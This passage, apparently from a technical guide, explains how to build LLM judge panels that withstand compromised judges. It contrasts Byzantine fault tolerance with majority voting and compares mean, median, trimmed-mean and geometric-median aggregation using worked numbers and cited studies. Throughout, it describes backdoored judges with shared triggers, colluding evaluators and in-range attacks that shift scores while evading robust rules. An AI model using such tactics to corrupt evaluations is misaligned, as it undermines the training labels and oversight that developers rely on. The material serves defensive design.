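Suppose a developer gets seven votes from five judges by asking one judge three times and the others once. If the three samples always agree, that judge effectively has three votes. With no attacker, the panel is right 88.1% of the time, compared with 94.2% if each judge had voted once. If the judge with three votes is compromised, the panel's accuracy falls to 41.0%, compared with 81.9% if each judge had one vote. A developer who samples a judge repeatedly should combine the samples into a single verdict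 and count it as one vote.

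## Where the comparison with Byzantine fault tolerance fails

Byzantine fault tolerance is the study of how a group can withstand members that may behave in any way, including maliciously. Its best-known result is that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f bad ones. Some designers of AI systems have applied this result to groups of models, but a judge panel faces a different problem, and several assumptions that engineers make when they use the result do not hold for judges.

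### Why three generals cannot agree

The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Several divisions of an army surround a city, each under its own general. The generals communicate only by messenger, and some of the generals may be traitors. The loyal generals must all follow the same plan, either attack or retreat. Lamport and colleagues reduced this to a smaller task in which one general, the commander, sends an order to the others, his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

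Suppose one of three generals is a traitor. The commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent the two lieutenants different orders. He must attack if the commander is loyal, and because he receives the same messages in both cases, he has to attack in both.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and he orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 1 tells Lieutenant 2 that the order was to attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey the commander and retreat. One loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats, so no procedure works for three generals.

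A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes on the order he received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three orders he has. If one lieutenant is the traitor, the loyal ones hear the true order at least twice. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three orders, so they make the same choice. Lamport and colleagues proved that tolerating f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 generals. If 3f were enough, three generals could tolerate one traitor by each playing the part of f generals, but the three-general case has no solution.

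The traitor succeeds by telling different people different things. Unforgeable signatures prevent this, because a commander who signs both an order to attack and an order to retreat is caught when the lieutenants compare them. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, found that with digital signatures, 2f + 1 processors are enough to reach agreement when f of them are faulty.

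### Why a panel with one aggregator avoids the problem

In the panels described so far, every judge sends its verdict to one program, the aggregator, which alone decides the label. A compromised judge therefore cannot send different verdicts to different members, and there are no separate decisions that could conflict. The attacker can still try to outvote the honest judges, and preventing that takes at least 2f + 1 judges when f are compromised.

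Designers of replicated computer services make a similar distinction. Such a service runs copies of a program, called replicas, on several machines, which have to agree on the order in which to process requests. *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services* (Yin, Martin and colleagues, 2003) describes a design in which one group of machines agrees on the order and another processes the requests. The design could tolerate faults in up to half of the replicas that processed requests, whereas earlier designs, which combined the two jobs, could tolerate faults in at most a third.

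Used as a safety margin, 3f + 1 allows two compromised judges on a panel of seven (f = 2), but two are enough to lower our panel's accuracy on the targeted items to 73.7%. The margin doesn't prevent this because neither bound takes the accuracy of honest judges into account.

Lamport and colleagues pointed out that a few traitors can sway a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and argued that neither plan could then be called bad. But on a judge panel, one of the two labels is wrong even when the honest judges are evenly divided.

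### The case for the analogy

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose running several AI models on the same input and acting only on an output that enough of them support. They recommend 3f + 1 models, so four to withstand one faulty model, and a quorum of at least 2f + 1 matching outputs. The models should differ in architecture, training data and vendor, and they should be isolated, so that a faulty one can influence the result only through its vote.

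They argue that the usual safeguards depend on a single model behaving well. Attackers get around a model's refusals by rewording prompts, mathematical verification does not scale to large models, and a model may behave deceptively. A vote can limit the effect of a faulty model even if no one knows which model is faulty or what is wrong with it. They cite the Space Shuttle, where four computers ran the same software and could vote to exclude one whose output differed. A fifth ran independently written software in case the other four shared a bug.

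Much of this applies to judge panels. Majority voting limits what one compromised judge can do, even if nobody has identified it, and isolation is sensible. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge the main limits. They note that a flaw shared by more than f models breaks the guarantee, that models with a common bias could "consistently agree on a bad decision", and that the method should complement other safety work.

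The problem is the claim that the method assures agreement on a correct outcome as long as the majority of modules are correct. In distributed computing, a correct component is one that follows the protocol, but a judge can follow its instructions faithfully and still choose the wrong label.

### Agreement does not make a label true

Lamport and colleagues considered a missile defence system in which several processors read the same radar. If the radar is faulty, their solution to the Byzantine generals problem ensures that all the processors use the same reading, but that reading may still be meaningless. A panel has the same problem when an attacker writes manipulative text into the item that all seven judges read.

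Language models can also agree on something false without any attacker. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured how eight small open-weight models changed their confidence in a claim after reading another agent's opinion, and used the results to simulate groups of 10,000. Simulated groups based on four of the eight models became confident in false claims. In real groups of twelve, average confidence in false claims ended at 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.79 for Gemma-3-4B, but only 0.14 for Llama-3.1-8B. All eight models had at most 9 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

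### Honest judges give different answers

When all working processors produce the same output from the same input, a dissenting vote is a sign of a fault. According to Lamport and colleagues, engineers who use majority voting to make computers reliable assume that processors behave this way. *Non-determinism in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Replication* (Cachin, Schubert and Vukolić, 2016) likewise notes that the standard method of replicating a service requires a deterministic application.

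Honest judges often disagree. With no attacker, our seven judges are unanimous on only 21.0% of items. deVadoss and Artzt suggest isolating or restarting a module that the others consistently outvote, but each honest judge in our panel is in the minority on 19.4% of items. A judge with a backdoor whose trigger appears in 2% of items is in the minority on 20.8%. Over 1,000 items, sampling noise typically moves either figure by more than a percentage point, so the two judges are hard to tell apart by this measure.

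Disagreement among honest judges also affects the quorum. For seven members and f = 2, the quorum is five matching votes. Five healthy replicas always reach it, whatever the other two do, because they all compute the same answer. When two compromised judges vote for the wrong label, the right label reaches the quorum only if all five honest judges choose it, which happens on 32.8% of the targeted items. The wrong label reaches the quorum on 5.8%, and the remaining 61.4% get no label. Even with no attacker, the panel fails to reach a quorum on 14.3% of items.

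*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) counts every mistaken member as faulty, which is one way to make the theory apply. But then f has to cover honest mistakes as well as compromised judges, and the number of mistakes changes from item to item. With seven honest judges and no attacker, the number of mistaken judges would exceed f = 2 on 14.8% of items.

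### The fault limit is an assumption

The designer of a Byzantine protocol chooses f, the number of faulty replicas to tolerate, rather than measuring it, and the proof holds only if no more than f replicas fail. Li and Mazières (2007) write in *Beyond One-third Faulty Replicas in Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems* that traditional protocols "make no guarantees whatsoever" beyond that limit. The limit of two compromised judges in our specification is likewise only a judgment about where attacks are likely to come from, and a third compromised judge would lower accuracy on the targeted items to 41.0%.

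The 3f + 1 theorem allows the traitors to collude, so it does not require failures to be independent. A designer relies on independence when arguing that more than f members are unlikely to fail at once. For example, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Six Sigma Agent* that a vote among five agents, each wrong 5% of the time, is wrong only 0.11% of the time. They treat the agents' errors as independent on the grounds that the agents run with different random seeds and sampling settings.

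### Independently written programs fail together

Software engineers had made the same assumption about N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to one specification and a voter compares the outputs. Knight and Leveson tested it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

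The programs were individually very reliable, and 23 of them were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together. Programs from the two universities shared some of these failures. Four programmers, for instance, had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to make the same mistakes.

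Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one small application and showed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence model predicts. Supporters of the method criticised the study, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at very high levels of reliability, so more testing cannot settle the matter for the most demanding uses.

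*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. It used the original specification and 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language. Of these combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests.

| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
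| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Most failures by one program, in a million tests | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |

The AI-written programs also failed together more often than independent programs would, even when they were written with different tools. In 158 pairs of programs written with different tools, both programs failed at least one test, and in 87 of those pairs they failed exactly the same tests. Many of the programs had used the wrong circle in the same geometric calculation. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 224 problems and twelve models. Programs from different models were more varied than programs from one model, but they still failed the same tests far more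 often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that a majority vote still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of the gain came from outvoting the few bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst groups of three failed only 419 times, each time because at least two members failed together. A vote among judges should likewise correct the errors of a few bad members but not errors that most members share. Programs are not judges, but Kohli's finding that nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones suggests that judges share errors too.

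### The aggregator must also be trustworthy

The 2f + 1 bound and the accuracy figures for our panel depend on the aggregator working correctly. An attacker who can alter the aggregator, or the file where it stores labels, controls every label without compromising any judge. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that the voting logic itself can contain bugs.

A developer could run several aggregators, but then a compromised judge could send each of them a different verdict, recreating the generals' problem. The 3f + 1 bound would then apply to the aggregators. Signed verdicts would help, since two aggregators could compare them and expose a judge that had signed both "yes" and "no". Most developers would probably find it simpler to protect one short program that counts votes.

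### What happens when language models run the protocol

A panel can also do without a trusted aggregator by having its models negotiate an answer among themselves. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether models can reach agreement.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50. In each round, every agent proposed a number, gave a reason, read the others' proposals and voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it. The agents had no reason to prefer any particular number, so this was about as easy as an agreement task can be.

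Berdoz and colleagues ran 600 trials with no hostile agents, and only 41.6% succeeded. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Merely mentioning in the prompt that hostile agents might be present lowered the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. They then added one to four hostile agents to a group of eight honest ones. The 3f + 1 limit permits up to three hostile agents in such a group, yet even one sharply reduced the success rate. This happened even though the hostile agents could not do what makes the generals' problem hard, which is to send different messages to different members. Most failed runs ended in a stalemate, and agreement on an invalid number was rare.

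Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest agents based on Llama-3.2-3B. In theory, such a group should withstand up to seven hostile agents. With four hostile agents, the honest ones agreed in 50%, 30% and 0% of trials at the three temperature settings tested (temperature controls how random a model's output is). With six, they never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

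Anand and Pappas then added a classical filter, software that removed the f highest and f lowest of the other agents' numbers before an honest agent saw them. With four hostile agents, agreement rose to 100%, 100% and 90% at the same three settings. Each percentage comes from only ten trials, but the improvement is too large to be noise.

The failures do not contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that a procedure for reaching agreement exists when a group has at least 3f + 1 members. A language model given a prompt does not necessarily carry out such a procedure. The models in both experiments were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and stronger ones may well do better. Still, there is no need to rely on the models to reach agreement themselves, because a few lines of ordinary code can count their votes without stalling.

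### What carries over to judge panels

Lamport and colleagues assumed that every message arrives intact, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can detect a missing message. A panel needs the same three properties. The aggregator should accept one verdict per judge per item, verify which judge sent it, and record a missing verdict as missing. The parser that Acharya and colleagues used violated the last requirement by scoring refusals as zero.

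Designers can also learn from Byzantine fault tolerance not to rely on what a suspect component reports about itself. In an experiment by Lee, Yun and colleagues, seven agents, one of them hostile, answered 30 commonsense questions and then revised their answers after reading one another's. Under an earlier method, each agent reported its own confidence and the others gave more weight to confident answers. The hostile agent claimed complete confidence, and the group's average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3%. When each agent instead scored the answers it received and discarded the worst, accuracy stayed at 69.5%. An aggregator should therefore not weight a judge's vote by its stated confidence.

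The filter that Anand and Pappas used transfers most directly, and it does not require an exact value for f. When they set it to remove six numbers from each end, even though only zero, two or four agents were hostile, the honest agents agreed in every trial. Without the filter, they agreed in 60%, 30% and 20% of trials respectively. The filter does not help with yes/no labels, because removing equal numbers of votes from each end of a sorted list leaves the majority unchanged. With scores, it can remove extreme values before the aggregator averages the rest. However, the hostile agents in this experiment pushed towards the extremes and did not know about the filter. Anand and Pappas warn that an attacker who chose numbers within the honest range could evade it.

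## Combining numerical scores: mean, median, trimmed mean and geometric median

A compromised judge that gives scores can choose how far to push the result, whereas one that gives yes/no labels can only cast a wrong vote. Several rules limit this influence, including the filter that removed the highest and lowest numbers and helped Anand and Pappas's agents agree. The rules differ in how many corrupted scores they can withstand and how much information from honest judges they discard.

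### Rules for a single score

Suppose our seven judges rate an answer from 1 to 10. Five are honest and give it 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7. The other two are compromised and both give it 10.

The mean adds up the scores and divides by their number:

(s1 + s2 + … + sn) / n

If scores have no upper limit, a single corrupted score can move the mean to any value. The mean's breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted inputs that can move an estimate arbitrarily far, is therefore 1/n for n scores.

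The median is the middle score when the scores are in order, or the average of the two middle scores if n is even. An attacker must control at least half of the scores to move the median arbitrarily far. With seven judges, that means four scores, so the breakdown point is 4/7.

The trimmed mean removes the k lowest and the k highest scores and averages the rest. If s(i) is the i-th lowest score, the formula is

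(s(k+1) + … + s(n−k)) / (n − 2k)

The trimmed mean removes the k highest and k lowest of n scores and averages the rest. It breaks when an attacker controls more than k of the scores, so its breakdown point is (k + 1)/n. Setting k to 0 gives the mean, and with seven judges, setting k to 3 gives the median.

| Rule | Corrupted scores needed to break it, out of seven | Result from the five honest scores | Result with the two 10s added |
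|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 5.4 | 6.71 |
| Trimmed mean, one per side | 2 | 5.33 | 6.6 |
| Trimmed mean, two per side | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Median | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Two corrupted scores are too few to break the median or the trimmed mean, but they raise both by a full point. Adding two high scores moves the median from the third-lowest honest score to the fourth-lowest. If a majority of the judges are honest, the median always stays between the lowest and highest honest scores. The trimmed mean has the same guarantee as long as k is at least the number of compromised judges, though the attacker can still move either result within that range.

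How much this matters depends on how far apart the honest judges' scores are. If they had given 2, 2, 3, 8 and 9, two corrupted 10s would have raised the median from 3 to 8, but the mean only from 4.8 to 6.29. When honest judges fall into two camps, a few corrupted scores can move the median from one camp to the other.

A one-point shift can also reverse a training label. Suppose the honest judges give a rival answer 4, 5, 6, 7 and 7, so its honest median of 6 beats the first answer's 5. If the two compromised judges each give the first answer 10 and the rival 1, the first answer's median rises to 6, the rival's falls to 5, and the panel prefers the wrong answer.

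*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) describes a working system from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that relies on the median. Five language models scored 2,849 answers to medical questions for seven kinds of harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system takes the median of the five scores for each kind of harm and labels an answer "critical" if any of the seven medians reaches 0.4.

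The judges differed widely in how high they scored. Gemma3-27B's scores for social harm averaged 2.08 times the panel's mean, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's scores for informational harm averaged 0.40 times the mean. The median limits the influence of one such judge. In one example, Gemma gave an answer 0.50 for epistemic harm, which covers problems such as promoting pseudoscience, but the panel's median was 0.20.

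Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa write that the system tolerates one or two unreliable judges on each kind of harm. This is true in the sense that the median stays within the range of the other judges' scores, but two judges can still change the verdict. If three honest judges give 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, their median is 0.3 and the answer passes. Adding two corrupted scores of 1.0 raises the median to 0.5, which makes the answer critical. An attacker can get a harmless answer flagged by raising the median on just one of the seven kinds of harm, but to get a harmful answer approved, it has to keep all seven medians below 0.4.

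### Scores on several attributes

Rubrics often require several scores, such as one for accuracy and one for clarity. A judge's verdict is then a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. The simplest robust rule is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median score for each attribute separately, as the medical panel does.

The geometric median treats each verdict as a whole. It is the point z with the smallest total distance to the judges' points:

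‖z − s1‖ + ‖z − s2‖ + … + ‖z − sn‖

Here ‖z − s1‖ is the straight-line distance between z and the first judge's scores, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each attribute. With only one attribute, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

We can picture each judge pulling z towards its own point. Under the mean, the pull grows with distance, so an extreme score has more influence than a moderate one. Under the geometric median, every judge pulls equally hard at any distance, and z settles where the pulls cancel. The attacker again needs to control at least half of the judges to drag z arbitrarily far.

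The geometric median depends on distances, so it also depends on the units. If accuracy runs from 0 to 100 and clarity from 1 to 5, the accuracy scores will dominate, so the designer should put all attributes on the same scale first. The coordinate-wise median does not have this problem.

### Finding the geometric median step by step

There is no general formula for the geometric median when judges score two or more attributes, so software finds it by repeated averaging. The standard method is the Weiszfeld iteration, which Acharya and colleagues use in this form:

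1. Start at the mean of all the judges' points.
2. Measure the distance from the current position to each judge's point.
3. Give each judge a weight of 1 divided by that distance. If the distance is almost zero, use a small fixed number instead, to avoid dividing by zero.
4. Move to the weighted average of the judges' points.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the position barely changes.

Suppose the judges score an answer for accuracy and clarity. The honest judges give (4, 5), (5, 6), (5, 4), (6, 5) and (7, 5), and the two compromised judges both give (10, 1). The mean of all seven scores is (6.71, 3.86). The compromised judges' scores are 4.35 away from it, so each gets a weight of 1/4.35, or 0.23. The nearest honest score, (7, 5), is 1.18 away and gets a weight of 0.85.

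The weighted average is (6.32, 4.38). The corrupted points are 5.00 away from it, so their weight falls to 0.20, and the next average is (6.14, 4.59). The average eventually settles at (6.00, 4.83). Each compromised judge starts with one seventh of the total weight, or 14.3%, and its share falls to 6.9% in the first step and 4.4% in the second.

The coordinate-wise median of the same scores is (6, 5), so the choice between the two robust rules hardly matters here. Acharya and colleagues argue for the geometric median with the example of a judge that gives (0, 5) when the true scores are (2.5, 2.5). Each number is within the scale, but the pair is far from the truth. However, the coordinate-wise median can resist such scores without any check for abnormal ones. If the other three judges in the example are accurate, it stays within the range of their scores on both attributes. A better argument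 for the geometric median is that the coordinate-wise median can have a separate error on every attribute, and these errors add up when there are many attributes.

### How the error grows as the attacker gains judges

The breakdown point does not tell us how large the error can be before the rule breaks. A result from robust statistics, which Acharya and colleagues take from earlier work by Minsker, does this for the geometric median. Let α be a number below one half. If at least a share 1 − α of the judges lie within distance r of the true scores, the geometric median lies within

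r × (1 − α) / √(1 − 2α)

of the true scores, wherever the other judges are.

The proof uses the picture of equal pulls. Suppose the geometric median is at distance D from the truth, with D greater than r. From there, the judges within r of the truth all lie in roughly its direction, so each exerts at least √(1 − r²/D²) of its pull towards the truth. Their combined pull towards the truth is at least (1 − α) × √(1 − r²/D²) of the panel's total, and the remaining judges can oppose it with at most α. The pulls can cancel only if the first quantity is no larger than the second, and solving for D gives the formula.

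| Share of judges outside the cluster (α) | Error limit, as a multiple of r |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.01 |
| 20% | 1.03 |
| 2 of 7 (28.6%) | 1.09 |
| 40% | 1.34 |
| 3 of 7 (42.9%) | 1.51 |
| 45% | 1.74 |
| 49% | 3.61 |
| 49.9% | 11.20 |

The limit hardly rises until about a third of the judges are outside the cluster, then rises without bound as α approaches one half. In the accuracy and clarity example, all five honest judges are within 1.6 of their own mean, (5.4, 5). If that mean is the truth, the formula limits the error to 1.75, and the actual error is 0.63.

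The formula treats honest judges that are far off the same as compromised ones. If two of the seven are compromised and one honest judge misreads the answer badly, α is 3/7. The distance r does not shrink as the panel grows, because it describes how far individual honest judges are from the truth. In an abstract for a 2026 workshop, Acharya and colleagues describe the error as converging towards zero as judges are added, but the upper bound in their full paper has no term that shrinks as the number of judges grows. They also prove in the full paper that, under their assumptions, adding judges cannot eliminate the error that corruption causes, whichever rule is used.

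Acharya and colleagues go on to calculate how likely it is that enough judges fall inside the cluster, if each judge fails independently at random. They allow an extra share β of the judges to fall outside it, where α + β must stay below one half. The error limit, with α + β in place of α, then holds with probability at least

1 − e^(−nβ²/2)

This probabilistic guarantee is informative only for very large panels. With seven judges and α = 2/7, β must be below 3/14, so the guaranteed probability is less than 15%. With β = 0.1, a 95% guarantee would require about 600 judges. The geometric result, which involves no probabilities, is the useful one for a real panel.

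### Tests of the geometric median on language-model judges

Acharya and colleagues used the name RoPoLL ("Robust Panel of LLM Judges") for a panel that combines its scores by geometric median. They compared this rule with the coordinate-wise median and with the mean, which Verga and colleagues had used for chat scores.

Their theory uses a model of corruption that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964. On each item, judge i works normally with probability 1 − a, and its scores are then correct on average. With probability a, which can differ between judges, its scores come from some other distribution, about which the model assumes nothing. If the corrupted scores average m and the true score is y, judge i shifts the panel's expected mean by

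a × (m − y) / n

An attacker who can make m arbitrarily large can shift the mean by any amount. Adding honest judges does not prevent this, because the attacker can increase m in proportion to n. Acharya and colleagues therefore call the bias of the mean unbounded.

For the experiments, they collected scores from 13 open-weight models with between 4 and 675 billion parameters. The items came from three benchmarks:

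- HelpSteer 2, with 1,000 answers that people had rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes.
- UltraFeedback, with 1,000 answers that GPT-4 had rated from 1 to 5 on four attributes.
- HelpSteer 3, with human preferences between two answers, expressed as one number from −4 to 4.

The main text of the full paper gives 2,017 items for HelpSteer 3, but the workshop version by Acharya and colleagues and the description of the published data both give 100. The HelpSteer 3 results are therefore probably less precise than the others.

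The researchers formed four panels of three judges each, with combined sizes of 21, 38, 53 and 89 billion parameters. For each judge and item, they replaced real scores with corrupted ones at a chosen rate, from 0% to 50%. They then measured each rule's root-mean-square error, which is a typical distance from the reference scores, with large errors weighted more heavily.

| Corrupted scores | Geometric median compared with the mean |
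|---|---|
| Zero on every attribute, as after a failed parse | Errors within 0.3 points of each other (89-billion panel) |
| The mirror image of the reference scores | Errors within 0.3 points of each other (89-billion panel) |
| The lowest or highest score on each attribute, at random | About 19% less error (38-billion panel, HelpSteer 2, 30% corruption) |
| Numbers far outside the scale | 10 to 1,000 times less error (89-billion panel) |

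The 19% gain is a reduction in error from about 1.45 to 1.18, with the same three judges at the same cost. The coordinate-wise median did worse than the geometric median in this test, but the two performed similarly under the other three kinds of corruption.

The 38-billion panel also beat the largest single judge, Mistral-Large-3, whose error was 1.55. That comparison is less informative because the single judge's scores were also corrupted on 30% of items, and there were no other judges' scores to offset them.

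With no added corruption, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's, and in the median case 0.9% higher. The researchers also tried replacing judges' scores with the reference scores plus moderate random noise. Replacing more scores made all three rules more accurate, presumably because the noisy copies were closer to the truth than the judges' own scores. The mean did slightly better than the other two. The geometric median therefore helps against errors in a consistent direction, but not against unbiased noise.

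### Limits of these results

The bias is bounded once the aggregator enforces the scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, f compromised judges out of n can move the mean by at most 9f/n points. For two judges out of seven, that is 2.57 points, which is still a large error. Treating an out-of-scale score as missing is better than clipping it to the nearest allowed value, because clipping would turn a corrupted 400 into a valid 10. The check is useful even without an attacker, because the published HelpSteer 2 data contain a score of −1 on a scale that starts at 0.

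Without out-of-scale numbers, the main evidence for the geometric median is the 19% result. Acharya and colleagues suggest that the gaps for zeros and mirrored scores are small because such scores happen to leave the panel's average roughly unchanged. This cannot fully explain the small gap for zeros, because replacing a positive score with zero always lowers the mean.

A simple calculation suggests another reason. Suppose the honest judges are always exactly right, and each of three judges independently gives the same wrong score, a distance D from the truth, with probability p. The root-mean-square errors are then

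mean: D × √(p² + p(1 − p)/3)

median: D × √(3p² − 2p³)

With p at 10%, the mean's error is 0.20D and the median's is 0.17D. With p at 30%, the mean's error is 0.40D and the median's is 0.46D. When two of the three judges are corrupted, the median equals the wrong score, while the mean moves only two thirds of the way to it. In this model the mean has the smaller error whenever p is above one sixth. The geometric median is the same as the median here because all the scores lie on one line.

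The study's most dramatic result has the same weakness. On HelpSteer 2, with 40% of scores replaced by numbers far outside the scale, the mean's error was about 4,951 and the geometric median's about 9.2, a ratio of roughly 540. But an estimate with an error of 9.2 is useless on a scale from 0 to 4. Even if we measure distance across all five attributes together, no two verdicts within the scale can be more than 8.9 apart. The error is this large because the panel is so small. At a corruption rate of 40%, at least two of the three judges are corrupted on 35% of items, and the geometric median of three points can tolerate only one corrupted point.

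Acharya and colleagues extended their theory to correlated judges, but their experiments also corrupted each judge independently, whereas judges that share a backdoor trigger are corrupted on the same items. In our specification, two of the seven judges react to the same trigger, which occurs in 2% of items, so 0.57% of the panel's scores are corrupted. If each judge were corrupted independently at that rate, two or more would be corrupted together on about 0.07% of items. With the shared trigger, this happens on 2% of items, about thirty times as often. The median still stays within the range of honest scores on those items, because that guarantee depends only on how many judges are compromised. On a panel of three, two judges with the same trigger would control the median on every triggered item.

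They also acknowledge that all the attacks were synthetic and call a large test on naturally occurring failures the most important next step.

### A test with colluding evaluators

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes a panel whose compromised members work together. In its system, DecentLLMs, one group of models answers a question and a second group, the evaluators, scores every answer. Each evaluator gives an answer five scores from 0 to 20 for faults such as invented facts and faulty logic, with higher scores being better. The system combines these scores by geometric median and returns the answer with the highest result.

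In the main example, eight honest evaluators scored ten answers. One answer came from a malicious agent, which Jo and Park simulated by inserting advertisements and changing numbers. The honest evaluators gave the malicious answer 0 to 39 points out of 100 and the best answer 66 to 100. Jo and Park then added one to seven colluding evaluators, which gave the malicious answer full marks and every other answer zero. The system still chose a correct answer with six colluding evaluators but chose the malicious one with seven.

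By the usual definition, it takes eight corrupted points out of 15 to break the geometric median. The rule failed with seven colluders and eight honest evaluators, so Jo and Park's explanation, that the colluders exceeded the rule's limit, doesn't fit that definition.

The pulls may explain this result. The seven colluders all gave the malicious answer perfect scores, so they pulled towards the same point. The eight honest evaluators probably found fault with different things, so their pulls pointed in somewhat different directions and partly cancelled. If their combined pull was weaker than the colluders' seven, the geometric median would sit exactly on the colluders' scores. This is consistent with the breakdown point, which concerns corrupted scores that move arbitrarily far away. If the colluders' scores were far enough away, the eight honest pulls would point in nearly the same direction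 and outweigh the colluders' seven. On a bounded scale, the attacker can gain more by keeping its scores closer to the honest ones.

Jo and Park's table of scores also lets us check what simpler rules would have done with each evaluator's total out of 100, assuming that the honest scores stayed the same:

| Rule | Five colluders | Six colluders | Seven colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of totals | Correct answer | Malicious answer | Malicious answer |
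| Geometric median of five scores (Jo and Park's result) | Correct answer | Correct answer | Malicious answer |
| Median of totals | Correct answer | Correct answer | Correct answer |

With seven colluders, the malicious answer's median total would have been 39, the highest honest score it received. The best answer's median would have been 66, the lowest honest score it received. The ordinary median therefore still ranks the best answer above the malicious one, while the geometric median withstands only one more colluder than the mean. These exact numbers will not carry over to other panels, because they come from a single question with an obviously bad answer, but the reason for the difference will. With an honest majority, the median of the totals always falls within the range of honest totals, and the geometric median does not guarantee this.

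### Choosing a rule

For a single score, the main choice is between the median and the trimmed mean. The median does not require the designer to guess how many judges are compromised, but it discards more information than the trimmed mean. With seven honest judges whose errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the median's typical error is about 21% larger than the mean's.

A trimmed mean loses less accuracy than a median when the panel is large and few judges are compromised. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compared such rules for distributed machine learning, in which a server combines updates from many computers. It measured how far each rule's result can be from the mean of the honest inputs, relative to how much those inputs vary. This worst-case error falls towards zero for the trimmed mean as the compromised share does, but not for the coordinate-wise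 or geometric median. Even with no attacker, a median can differ from the mean when honest scores are lopsided. In our example, they are 5 and 5.4.

Allouah and colleagues also propose a step that reduces this error. Before applying a robust rule, the aggregator replaces each judge's score with the average of the n − f scores closest to it, including itself, where f is the assumed number of compromised judges. Suppose the honest scores are 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7, two compromised judges each give a 10, and f = 2. The first four scores all become 5.4 and the other three become at least 5.4. The median is then 5.4, which is also the mean of the honest scores. The method works well here because the two 10s are far from most of the honest scores. Allouah and colleagues tested it on image classifiers, not on language-model judges.

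| Situation | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| The designer expects random errors but no attack | Mean |
| One score per item, and the number of compromised judges is uncertain | Median |
| One score per item, a large panel, and a reliable upper limit of f compromised judges | Trimmed mean, removing f scores per side |
| Several attributes, but training uses only the total | Median of the judges' totals |
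| Several attributes, each used separately | Coordinate-wise median |
| Several attributes, used together as a profile, with corruption likely on many of them at once | Geometric median |

Under any of these rules, the aggregator should recalculate how many compromised judges it can tolerate with the remaining scores whenever a score is missing or outside the scale. None of these rules removes corrupted scores that look normal. In our example, two 7s would have raised the median from 5 to 6, just as the two 10s did.

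For our panel of seven, with up to two compromised judges, the median and the two-per-side trimmed mean both give 6 in the worked example. They can differ if more than two judges are compromised. If the judge that gave 7 were also compromised and gave 10 instead, the median would stay at 6 but the trimmed mean would rise to 7. Since the limit of two is only an assumption, the median is the safer default.

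## Corrupted scores that stay inside the normal range

A rule's breakdown point does not limit small shifts in the panel's score, which are often all an attacker needs. In an in-range attack, also called an inlier attack, the compromised judges choose scores within the spread of the honest judges' scores.

Five honest judges scored the answer 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7. The table shows what happens when the two compromised judges give less extreme scores.

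| The two corrupted scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest scores only) | 5.4 | 5 |
| 10 and 10 | 6.71 | 6 |
| 7 and 7 | 5.86 | 6 |
| 6 and 6 | 5.57 | 6 |

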